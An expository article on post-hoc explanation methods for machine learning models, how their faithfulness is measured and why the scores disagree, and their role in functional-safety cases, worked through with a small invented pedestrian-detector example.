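# Combining post-hoc explanation methods and testing their faithfulness, with their use in functional safety

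## Explanation families, faithfulness and functional safety

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that someone produces after training, without changing the model. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a machine learning algorithm adjusts numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Explanations are needed because the finished numbers mean little to a human reader. Engineers build such models into cars, aircraft and hospital equipment, where a wrong output can injure someone. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

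Explanation methods fall roughly into three families. An attribution assigns each input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood-test result) a number for how much it contributed to the output. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. An example-based explanation points to cases, such as the training items that most affected an output. Each family has a different idea of what it means to explain an output, so two correctly calculated explanations of the same model can look incompatible.

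### A detector with three cues

A small invented example makes this visible. Suppose a car's camera system reduces each image to three yes/no cues. The cue x1 equals 1 if the image contains an upright body outline, x2 equals 1 if it contains a head, and x3 equals 1 if it contains legs. Suppose also that training has produced this score for the presence of a pedestrian:

s = 2·x1 + max(x2, x3)

The term max(x2, x3) is the larger of the two values, so a head or a pair of legs adds one point, and both together add only one. The system raises an alarm when the score s exceeds 2.5. The image to explain shows all three cues, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the score is 3. Most attribution methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the features being absent. Here the baseline is (0, 0, 0), with a score of 0.

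| Body outline (x1) | Head (x2) | Legs (x3) | Score s | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The table shows the detector's complete behaviour, so anyone can check an explanation against it. A real image network has far too many possible inputs for such a table.

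### Attributions

The most direct attribution method removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls. Removing the body outline lowers the detector's score from 3 to 1. Removing only the head or only the legs leaves the score at 3, because either one is enough to keep the maximum at 1. The leave-one-out attribution is therefore (2, 0, 0). Its entries add up to 2, but the score at the input is 3 points above the baseline, so one point is not attributed to any feature.

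Shapley values close that gap. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a model, the features are the players and the score is the payoff. Starting from the baseline, one adds the features one by one, notes how much the score rises as each arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, the value of feature i is

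φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves i out, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the score with only the features in S present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

The detector's three features can be added in six orders. The body outline always contributes 2. The head contributes 1 if it is added before the legs, which happens in three of the six orders, and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.5. The same is true of the legs. The Shapley attribution is therefore (2, 0.5, 0.5), which sums to 3.

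*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the name SHAP to the version in which v(S) is the model's expected output given the features that are present. Replacing absent features with fixed baseline values, as for the detector, is simpler. Either way, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in 10,000 factorial different orders. In practice, software samples some of the orders or uses other approximations.

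Gradients are far cheaper. A gradient collects the slopes of a function, one for each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the size of each pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. Near a given image x0, a straight-line approximation can stand in for the complicated score S of a deep network:

S(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, with w = ∂S/∂x at x0

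The vector w holds one number for each colour channel of each pixel. Taking the largest magnitude across the channels at each pixel gives a saliency map. The calculation needs a single backward pass through the network.

A slope's weakness is that it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a plain gradient assigns x an attribution of zero, even though only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

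Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x and multiplies by the distance covered:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

In the one-variable example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the path length of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. For any function that is smooth almost everywhere, Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. For images, the baseline is often an all-black picture, and 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to approximate the average along the path.

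Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire change of 1 to x1, because x1 is always the smaller value on the straight path. Shapley values give each variable one half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Both answers are complete, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of them. In the detector example, if the cues can take values between 0 and 1, x2 and x3 stay equal all along the straight path, and the maximum has no single gradient at a tie. Integrated Gradients gives the body outline its 2 points, but the division of the last point depends on how the software breaks ties.

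### Surrogates

The best-known local surrogate method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It needs no access to the inside of the model. The procedure first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and gives each part an on/off switch. It then turns off random selections of parts, runs the model on each altered input, and records the outputs. Finally it fits a simple model g to those records, giving more weight to the altered inputs that stayed close to the original:

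choose g to minimise Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is an altered input, z′ is its list of switches, π(z) increases as z gets closer to the original input, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. Usually, g is a weighted sum over at most K parts, where K is the number of parts a reader can take in.

The explanation can fail in two ways, however the samples are drawn. First, the parts may be unable to represent what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. Second, the model may be so nonlinear near the input that no weighted sum fits it well.

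A global surrogate approximates the whole model with something readable, such as a short decision tree, trained to reproduce the original's outputs on many inputs. Its fidelity is how often its decisions match the original's. Even a good local surrogate may not describe the model away from the input it explains, since a feature can matter a great deal around that input and hardly at all across the rest.

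Surrogates and attributions overlap. LIME's surrogate weights give one number per feature, as an attribution does, and Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values under one particular choice of π with no complexity penalty.

### Examples

Influence functions trace an output back to the training data. They estimate how the model's error on a test case would change if one training example had been absent. The honest way to find out is to delete the example and train again, which is hopelessly slow if repeated for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. It calculates how the trained parameters would shift if one example z counted very slightly more, and then how that shift would change the loss, a measure of error, on the test case:

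I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. With n training examples, deleting z changes the test loss by about −I/n. The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not generally true of deep networks.

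A training image's similarity to a test image does not determine how it influences the model's prediction. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made the model less confident that a test 7 was a 7. A search for similar images with the same label would have presented that training image as support for the label 7.

Prototypes are a small set of typical cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) paraphrases their message to the user as "you were classified like these cases", and describes a common supplement called criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Most selection methods use only the data, according to *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023). Prototypes and criticisms then describe the dataset, and they help explain a model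 only if someone runs the model on them or selects them using the model's outputs or internal representation. Readers can also misjudge which similarity mattered. If a model groups two objects because both are round, and both are also red, a person may well conclude that the model grouped them by colour.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, as close as possible to it, for which the model's decision is different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate the idea with a loan: the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000, and at £45,000 it would have agreed. To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x and a desired output y′, they minimise

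λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the output towards y′, the distance d keeps x′ near x, and the procedure raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The choice of distance matters. For a network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and race (coded 0 or 1), a plain squared distance produced counterfactual students whose race was −0.3 or −1.0. The variable had to be forced to 0 or 1 to get sensible cases.

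The same experiment shows that when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, this is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. Once race could take only its two real values, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged, even though the network used race for all students.

### Why the answers differ

The table shows the detector's counterfactuals. Removing the body outline lowers the score to 1 and ends the alarm. Removing only the head or only the legs does nothing, but removing both lowers the score to 2, which is also under the threshold of 2.5. There are thus two smallest counterfactuals, meaning that every change in them is necessary: removing x1, or removing both x2 and x3. A search that counts changed cues and stops at the nearest counterfactual would return only the removal of x1.

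All these answers are correct calculations on the same formula. They differ because the head and the legs are redundant, and either is enough to earn the same point. Leave-one-out removes one cue while its substitute is still there, so the loss is zero. Shapley values average over cases with and without the substitute and give one half, although actually removing a head changes the score by either 1 or 0. The counterfactual pair shows that either cue will do, but not how much they contribute. A reader who wants to know both how the cues are related and how much they contribute needs more than one kind of explanation, which is the simplest reason for combining methods.

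### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and they use a hypothetical system to show why this is a mistake. The system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlighted content words look plausible but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. People shown these highlights would still get better at their task, because they could recognise wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation.

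The system is fictional, but some real saliency methods carry the same risk. An edge detector is standard image software that traces sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports that an edge detector's output looks strikingly similar to the maps from some saliency methods. The edge detector would outline a pedestrian just as neatly if the network had learned nothing, yet a neat outline is what most people would hope to find behind the label "pedestrian".

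Conversely, an explanation can look absurd and still expose a real fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on either subject. The classifier was relying on a quirk of the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

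Looking at an explanation is thus a poor way to judge it. Suppose a heat-map for the label "bird" highlights the sky. The model may be relying on the background, or the model may be fine and the map wrong, and a person cannot tell which from the picture, as *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) observes. A map that highlights the bird could also be wrong, though fewer people will think to question it. It also does not help if the explanation would make a good argument for the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on written explanations in tasks that combine images and text, stresses that sound reasons for an answer are independent of how the model arrived at it. The reasoning that a language model writes alongside its answer differs from a post-hoc explanation because it is model output, not a calculation performed on the finished model.

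Whether someone needs a faithful explanation depends on what they will use it for. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the cause of an error. An unfaithful explanation gives the clinician the wrong grounds for relying on the model and leads the developer to fix the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who assumes that an explanation of a reoffending score shows the model's actual basis for it. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind for her. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since anything simpler than the model leaves something out, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.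 Several numerical scores are now designed to do this, but they do not always rank explanations the same way.

### Functional safety and the safety case

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control functions working correctly or failing safely. For example, a car's automatic brake protects people only if its sensors, software and actuators work correctly, or if a fault leaves the car in a safe state. A crumple zone is not part of functional safety because it protects people by its shape.

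Safety engineering starts from hazards, which are situations that put life at risk. For the automatic brake, one hazard is that the car keeps driving towards a person in its path. Engineers estimate how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Where the risk is too high, they write safety requirements that make the hazard rarer or limit its consequences. For example, the detector might be required to raise an alarm for every pedestrian in the car's path early enough for the car to stop. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes validation, which establishes that the requirements are right for the intended use, from verification, which establishes that the system meets them. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated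 use. A safety case for a detector on city streets by day therefore does not cover a country road at night.

This way of working assumes that someone can write down what each part should do. That is realistic for conventional brake software, where a specification can fix the response to every range of pedal pressure and reviewers can trace each line of code to a requirement. Developers turn to machine learning largely where they cannot write such a specification. "Detect pedestrians", for example, does not specify whether a person in a wheelchair or a child in a carnival costume counts, at what distance the system must detect them, or how much of the body can be hidden. The training data settle these questions implicitly and perhaps inconsistently, so verifiers have no complete specification to check against. Testing cannot fully make up for this, because a network that handles one image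 correctly may fail on a slightly different one.

Medical models also lack a specification. Developers often take human performance as the standard to beat, but Jia and colleagues note that it varies between clinicians and in the same clinician over time. Clinicians may also disagree about the best treatment. Jia and colleagues propose that explanations can partly stand in for the missing specification, because experts who can see which factors a model's predictions rest on can validate the model directly by comparing those factors with clinical knowledge.

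That comparison is reliable only if the explanation is. A safety reviewer who receives the leave-one-out attribution (2, 0, 0) for the pedestrian detector might read the zeros as proof that heads and legs play no part in the alarm, and so see no reason to order tests with both hidden. Yet a person standing behind a parked car with an umbrella over their head may show the camera only a body outline. The score is then 2, and the car gives no alarm. The Shapley values would at least have shown that the detector used all three cues, and the counterfactual that removes head and legs together describes exactly this case.

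## Faithfulness scores computed by changing the input

Without a complete table like the pedestrian detector's, researchers have to test explanations on samples of a model's behaviour. They change the input, run the model again, and compare the new output with the output they would expect from the explanation. They need access to the model but not a correct explanation to compare against. They also have to decide which changes to try and what counts as agreement, and they have done this in many different ways. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with automatic measures of explanation quality. After merging measures that work alike, they had 41 groups, not all of them about faithfulness.

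### Attributions read as predictions

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the mean squared gap between the output change that an attribution predicts and the change that actually occurs:

INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( Iᵀφ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here φ is the attribution, f the model and x the input. I is a change subtracted from the input, and E_I is the average over all the changes the evaluator tries. Lower infidelity is better. In the detector every cue equals 1 and the baseline is 0, so removing some cues means subtracting 1 from each of them, and Iᵀφ is the sum of their attributions. Infidelity therefore tests whether the attributions of any removed features add up to the fall in the model's score.

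The detector has seven possible removals:

| Cues removed | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by leave-one-out (2, 0, 0) | Fall predicted by Shapley (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Leave-one-out is off by a full point on two of the seven removals, so its infidelity is 2/7. The Shapley attribution is off by half a point on four of them, so its infidelity is 4 × 0.5² / 7 = 1/7, and it looks more faithful. But if the evaluator tests the same model and explanations by removing only one cue at a time, the ranking reverses, because leave-one-out makes no errors and scores 0 while Shapley scores 1/6. With the six removals that leave at least one cue in place, the two tie at 1/6.

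Yeh and colleagues proved results that explain this. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is leave-one-out when the changes are single removals, and Shapley when they are removals of feature sets, weighted as in the regression that Lundberg and Lee used. The evaluator's choice of removals therefore largely determines which attribution scores best. With equal weight on all seven removals, neither is the best. The lowest infidelity is 5/56, at (1.875, 0.375, 0.375). It cannot reach zero because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce the maximum of two cues.

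Faithfulness correlation makes a weaker demand. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a number of features to remove, draw random sets S of that size, and compute

FC(φ) = corr_S ( Σ_{i∈S} φ_i , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

This is the correlation coefficient between the summed attributions and the falls in output, and higher is better. The score now depends only on whether the sums rise and fall in step with the effects, not on whether they match them in size. For the detector, leave-one-out, Shapley and the absurd attribution (100, 1, 1) all get a perfect 1, with sets of one cue or of two. Inputs with many features have too many sets to test them all, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

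### Selected features read as necessary or sufficient

Some explanations select features without giving them numbers. In work on text, such a selection is called a rationale, and one can always make one from an attribution by taking the top few words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages, proposed two scores for a rationale R. With m as the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted,

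comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depended on the words in the rationale. A high score is good, because it means the model's confidence fell when those words were removed. Sufficiency tests whether those words were enough to support the output. Despite the name, a low score is good, because it means the model's confidence stayed up when it was given only the rationale.

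These are different claims, as we can see by using the detector's score s in place of the probability. Removing the body outline (x1) lowers the score from 3 to 1. Also removing the head (x2) leaves it at 1, because the legs still earn the last point, so {x1} and {x1, x2} both have a comprehensiveness of 2. Keeping only the outline gives a score of 2, so {x1} has a sufficiency of 1. Keeping both the outline and the head gives the full 3 points, so {x1, x2} has a sufficiency of 0. A reviewer who looked only at comprehensiveness would see no reason to mention the head.

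The set of all three cues scores best, with a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 0, even though it leaves no cue out. Rationales can therefore only be compared at equal length. DeYoung and colleagues either cut every attribution to the average length of the human rationales for that dataset, or average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

They also scored random attributions. On film reviews, LIME clearly beat random word scores on both measures, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. Attention weights are numbers inside some networks that set how much each word feeds into the network's summary of the text. On pairs of sentences that the model had to label as agreeing, contradicting or neither, attention weights did better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency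 (0.583 against 0.487). On the film reviews, attention matched the human-marked passages better than LIME did, but LIME was better on both faithfulness scores, so agreement with people was not a reliable guide to faithfulness.

### Attributions read as rankings

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid fixing a length by removing pixels gradually. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels disappear, most important first. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred canvas and restores the pixels in the same order:

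deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x with the top fraction t removed) dt

insertion = ∫₀¹ f(canvas with the top fraction t restored) dt

A smaller area under the curve is better for deletion, and a larger one is better for insertion. A related score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop in output over the first L removal steps. All three scores use only the order of the features. Leave-one-out and Shapley both rank the detector's body outline first and tie the head and legs, so both produce the deletion sequence 3, 1, 1, 0 and the insertion sequence 0, 2, 3, 3. The half-point differences that separated the two methods under infidelity therefore have no effect on these scores.

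Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map, as *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains. Deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few decisive regions, because the probability then falls fast. Insertion starts from an almost empty canvas, so it favours more spread-out maps, which bring in secondary information early. Making the grid used to compute the maps finer improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340.

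### Disagreement as an unfinished definition

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are to be expected. In their account every score of this type consists of three choices: the comparisons (which altered inputs to try), the assessment (what counts as a good response from the model to each), and the aggregation (how to turn the assessments into one number). They rewrote eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The scores above fit as follows:

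| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation | Claim read into the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted fall | Mean | The numbers predict the fall |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Actual fall paired with summed attributions | Correlation | The numbers track the fall |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Fall in output | Single value | The output depends on these features |
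| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output retained | Single value | These features are enough |
| Deletion, AOPC | Top-ranked features removed step by step | Fall in output | Mean | The first-ranked features matter most |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored step by step | Output recovered | Mean | The first-ranked features restore the output soonest |

They prove that the choices matter with a small model that has four yes/no features and a score of 20 at the input to be explained. They compare three attributions, (12, 3, 2, 1), (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3), and each is best on a different measure. The first has the best infidelity when features are removed one at a time, at 0 against 25.5 and 28. The second has the best sufficiency of its top two features, at 13 against 19 and 14. The third has the best comprehensiveness, at 19 against 14 and 15. The model is not peculiar,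 since adding a feature never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three explanations for this kind of conflict. People might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, agree on the idea but fill in its details differently for different uses, or measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. They favour the second explanation. All eight scores share one standard, which is whether a claim about the model's behaviour is correct, but an attribution alone does not specify a claim. The list (2, 0.5, 0.5) can be a set of predicted falls, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top two cues. Until someone specifies which, there is no definite answer to whether the list is accurate. On this view, one settles a disagreement by asking what people will use the explanation for.

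Their test case is credit decisions. US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons when a machine learning model makes the decision. They group the inputs into factors an applicant can understand, such as credit history, and use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. The notice to the applicant names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices of equal length in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation does, which raises the question of whether the design choices in that faithfulness score suit a credit notice.

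There are fairly clear reasons to choose a reference applicant near the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The official commentary on the regulation lists, as one acceptable method, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants who want to qualify next time also need to know where they fell short of that score. The bank's procedure permits a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

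Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default (the scale on which the procedure measures risk) by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

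Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. The same problem arises with the detector's head and legs. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle which treatment of interactions should determine a notice's content, and they leave the choices of assessment and aggregation to later work. Their account explains well why scores conflict, but it is less developed as a method for choosing a score, since even a case with a regulation, an official commentary and a stated purpose narrowed down only one of the choices.

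### Disagreement as unreliability

A less charitable reading is that the scores are poor measures. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded that some such scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The best-known evidence for this reading comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which borrowed its tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. Consistency is necessary for a test to be valid but not sufficient, so inconsistent results are enough to identify a bad test even when the right answers are unknown.

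They trained an image network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. For all 10,000 test images, they made maps with four attribution methods and, for comparison, an edge detector. They scored the maps with two versions of AOPC, one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant, and with the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone. To remove a pixel, they replaced it with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

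The first test treats each image as a judge that ranks the methods. Krippendorff's α measures how far the judges agree:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector, which tended to get the same rank on each image, it was 0.37.

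The second test compares the scores with each other. For SHAP maps, the scores from removing the most relevant pixels first and the least relevant pixels first agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but for deep Taylor decomposition the correlation was 0.16. The single-pixel correlation score had a weak negative correlation with the least-relevant-first score for every method. The replacement colour also changed which method ranked first under most-relevant-first removal: with the average colour it was a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, and with random colours it was SHAP.

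The most awkward result is that the edge detector was among the best methods under least-relevant-first removal. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low relevance to large areas of flat colour, and that replacing these with the average colour removes little that the network could use. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, changing all the pixels along an edge to the average colour only alters the edge's contrast, so the information in the supposedly important pixels survives. The edge map was thus roughly correct in marking the flat areas as unimportant to this network. But edge detection does not use the network, so a good score for one model does not show that a method responds to what the model has learned.

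These tests limit the account of incomplete definitions without refuting it. Removing the most relevant pixels first tests a different claim from removing the least relevant first, so Shanklin and colleagues would predict the low agreement between the two. A low α is also ambiguous, because one method may really be better on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of lorries. The score would then be sound on each picture, and the only mistake would be choosing a method by its average score. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, a 2024 paper that adopts two of these reliability tests, calls for the same ranking across all images so that a method can be chosen this way. A ranking that depends on the replacement colour, however, looks like measurement error, because few users of an explanation mean to claim anything about random as opposed to average colours. Shanklin and colleagues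 accept that the choice of replacement can be either a matter of definition or a source of measurement error.

Tomsett and colleagues studied one network on one task and present their results as proof only that such scores can be unreliable. They advise anyone who uses a score to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The trouble with replacement colours arises because changing the input can create an image that no camera would produce, such as a pedestrian with a flat grey patch where the legs should be. If the output falls when the patch appears, the cause may be the missing legs or the patch itself. Petsiuk and colleagues note that in insertion, a classifier may confidently classify the image as a balloon if the first region restored to a plain canvas happens to be oval.

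In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that training constrains a model on inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs, the output depends partly on the model's prior, which is its default leaning when it has little evidence, and on the random numbers from which training started. The same explanation could therefore score differently on two networks that behave alike on ordinary images, for reasons unrelated to the features in question.

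Researchers have proposed several repairs, each with a cost:

- **Blurring.** Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which shows fewer sharp artificial edges. This raised the insertion scores of all the methods they compared. It did not help with deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they kept constant colours there.
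- **Removing patches.** Yeh and colleagues point out that deleting scattered pixels loses very little information, since the neighbouring pixels remain. They remove whole squares instead, which also cuts the amount of computation.
- **Realistic replacements.** *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 review, describes one group that fills the gap with a generative network and another that inserts values from the original data. A generator that sees a torso may well paint in a new pair of legs, though, and then the legs have not gone. Values borrowed from other images can be realistic one by one and still make an impossible picture.
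- **Changing the training.** Hase and colleagues alter the training process itself, and report explanations and scores closer to what people take them to mean. They also found that some ways of replacing features produce stranger inputs than others.

The last repair is the most thorough, but it can't be applied to a finished model. Neither can retraining after feature removal, because the score then describes a new model. For a network already in a car, the evaluator has to choose a replacement for the removed pixels, and Tomsett and colleagues note that nobody can currently tell in advance which one will keep the images natural. It is therefore sensible to compute the score with more than one replacement and check whether the ranking stays the same.

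### Twenty scores on seventeen methods

Tomsett and colleagues tested two kinds of score on one network. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger comparison called LATEC. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 scores, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 measure stability under small changes, and 3 measure simplicity. The data are ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds (sets of points in space that trace an object's surface). LATEC uses three datasets and three network designs for each type of data. The study produced 326,790 maps and 378,000 scores in total.

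The faithfulness scores often contradicted each other. On images, occlusion, which hides one region at a time and is the method closest to leave-one-out, came 2nd of 17 on faithfulness correlation, 14th on infidelity and 15th on deletion. An attention-based method came first on three faithfulness scores and last on sufficiency. Klein and colleagues tested whether the scores agreed on a method's rank significantly better than random rankings would. Across the image datasets and networks, the faithfulness scores agreed this well in fewer than half of the cases on average. They always did for Expected Gradients, a form of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, and never did for occlusion. The amount of disagreement hardly varied between datasets or network designs, so choosing a different model does not avoid it.

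The type of data affected the results far more. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images (14.7 of 17) and the best on point clouds (5.2 of 14). Within one type of data, rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks. A team that has compared methods on street photographs therefore has some basis for applying the result to other photographs, but very little for applying it to point clouds from a laser scanner.

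Because the scores conflict, Klein and colleagues rank the methods separately on each score, after combining results across datasets and networks, and report the mean rank and its spread. They recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it did well on faithfulness and stability. Their tables support this for images, where its mean faithfulness rank was 5.9 of 17, although a SHAP variant did better at 4.8. On point clouds, Expected Gradients had a mean rank of 8.0 of 14, about the middle. A mean rank also mixes scores that test different claims, so it is of limited help to someone who needs to know whether the highlighted region was sufficient, for example. And because the study compares methods only with each other, the top-ranked method could still describe the model poorly.

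### Work from 2025 and 2026

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write ten faithfulness scores in a common notation, including infidelity (recast as a correlation), faithfulness correlation, deletion and insertion. They prove that one attribution method can be the best on all ten at once, which appears to remove the conflict between the scores. The proof assumes that a method exists whose summed attributions correlate as well as possible with the output changes for every input and every collection of removals.

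The pedestrian detector violates that assumption. Removing x1, then x1 and x2, then only x2 lowers the output by 2, 2 and 0. For a perfect correlation, the summed attributions of the removed features must be equal in the first two cases, so x2 must have an attribution of zero. Removing x2, then x3, then both lowers the output by 0, 0 and 1, which requires x2 and x3 to have the same attribution, above zero. No attribution satisfies both requirements. The theorem covers only models for which such an ideal attribution exists, and a single pair of redundant features is enough to rule that out, so the theorem is compatible with the reversals that Shanklin and colleagues constructed.

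Some faithfulness scores for language models remove words in proportion to their attributions, so a method that gives high values to many words removes more of the text than one that gives high values to only a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can penalise methods unfairly, and corrects for how much information each method is expected to remove. The corrected curves also show whether a method finds a small set of words that is enough for the output (sufficiency) or a broad set on which the output depends (comprehensiveness).

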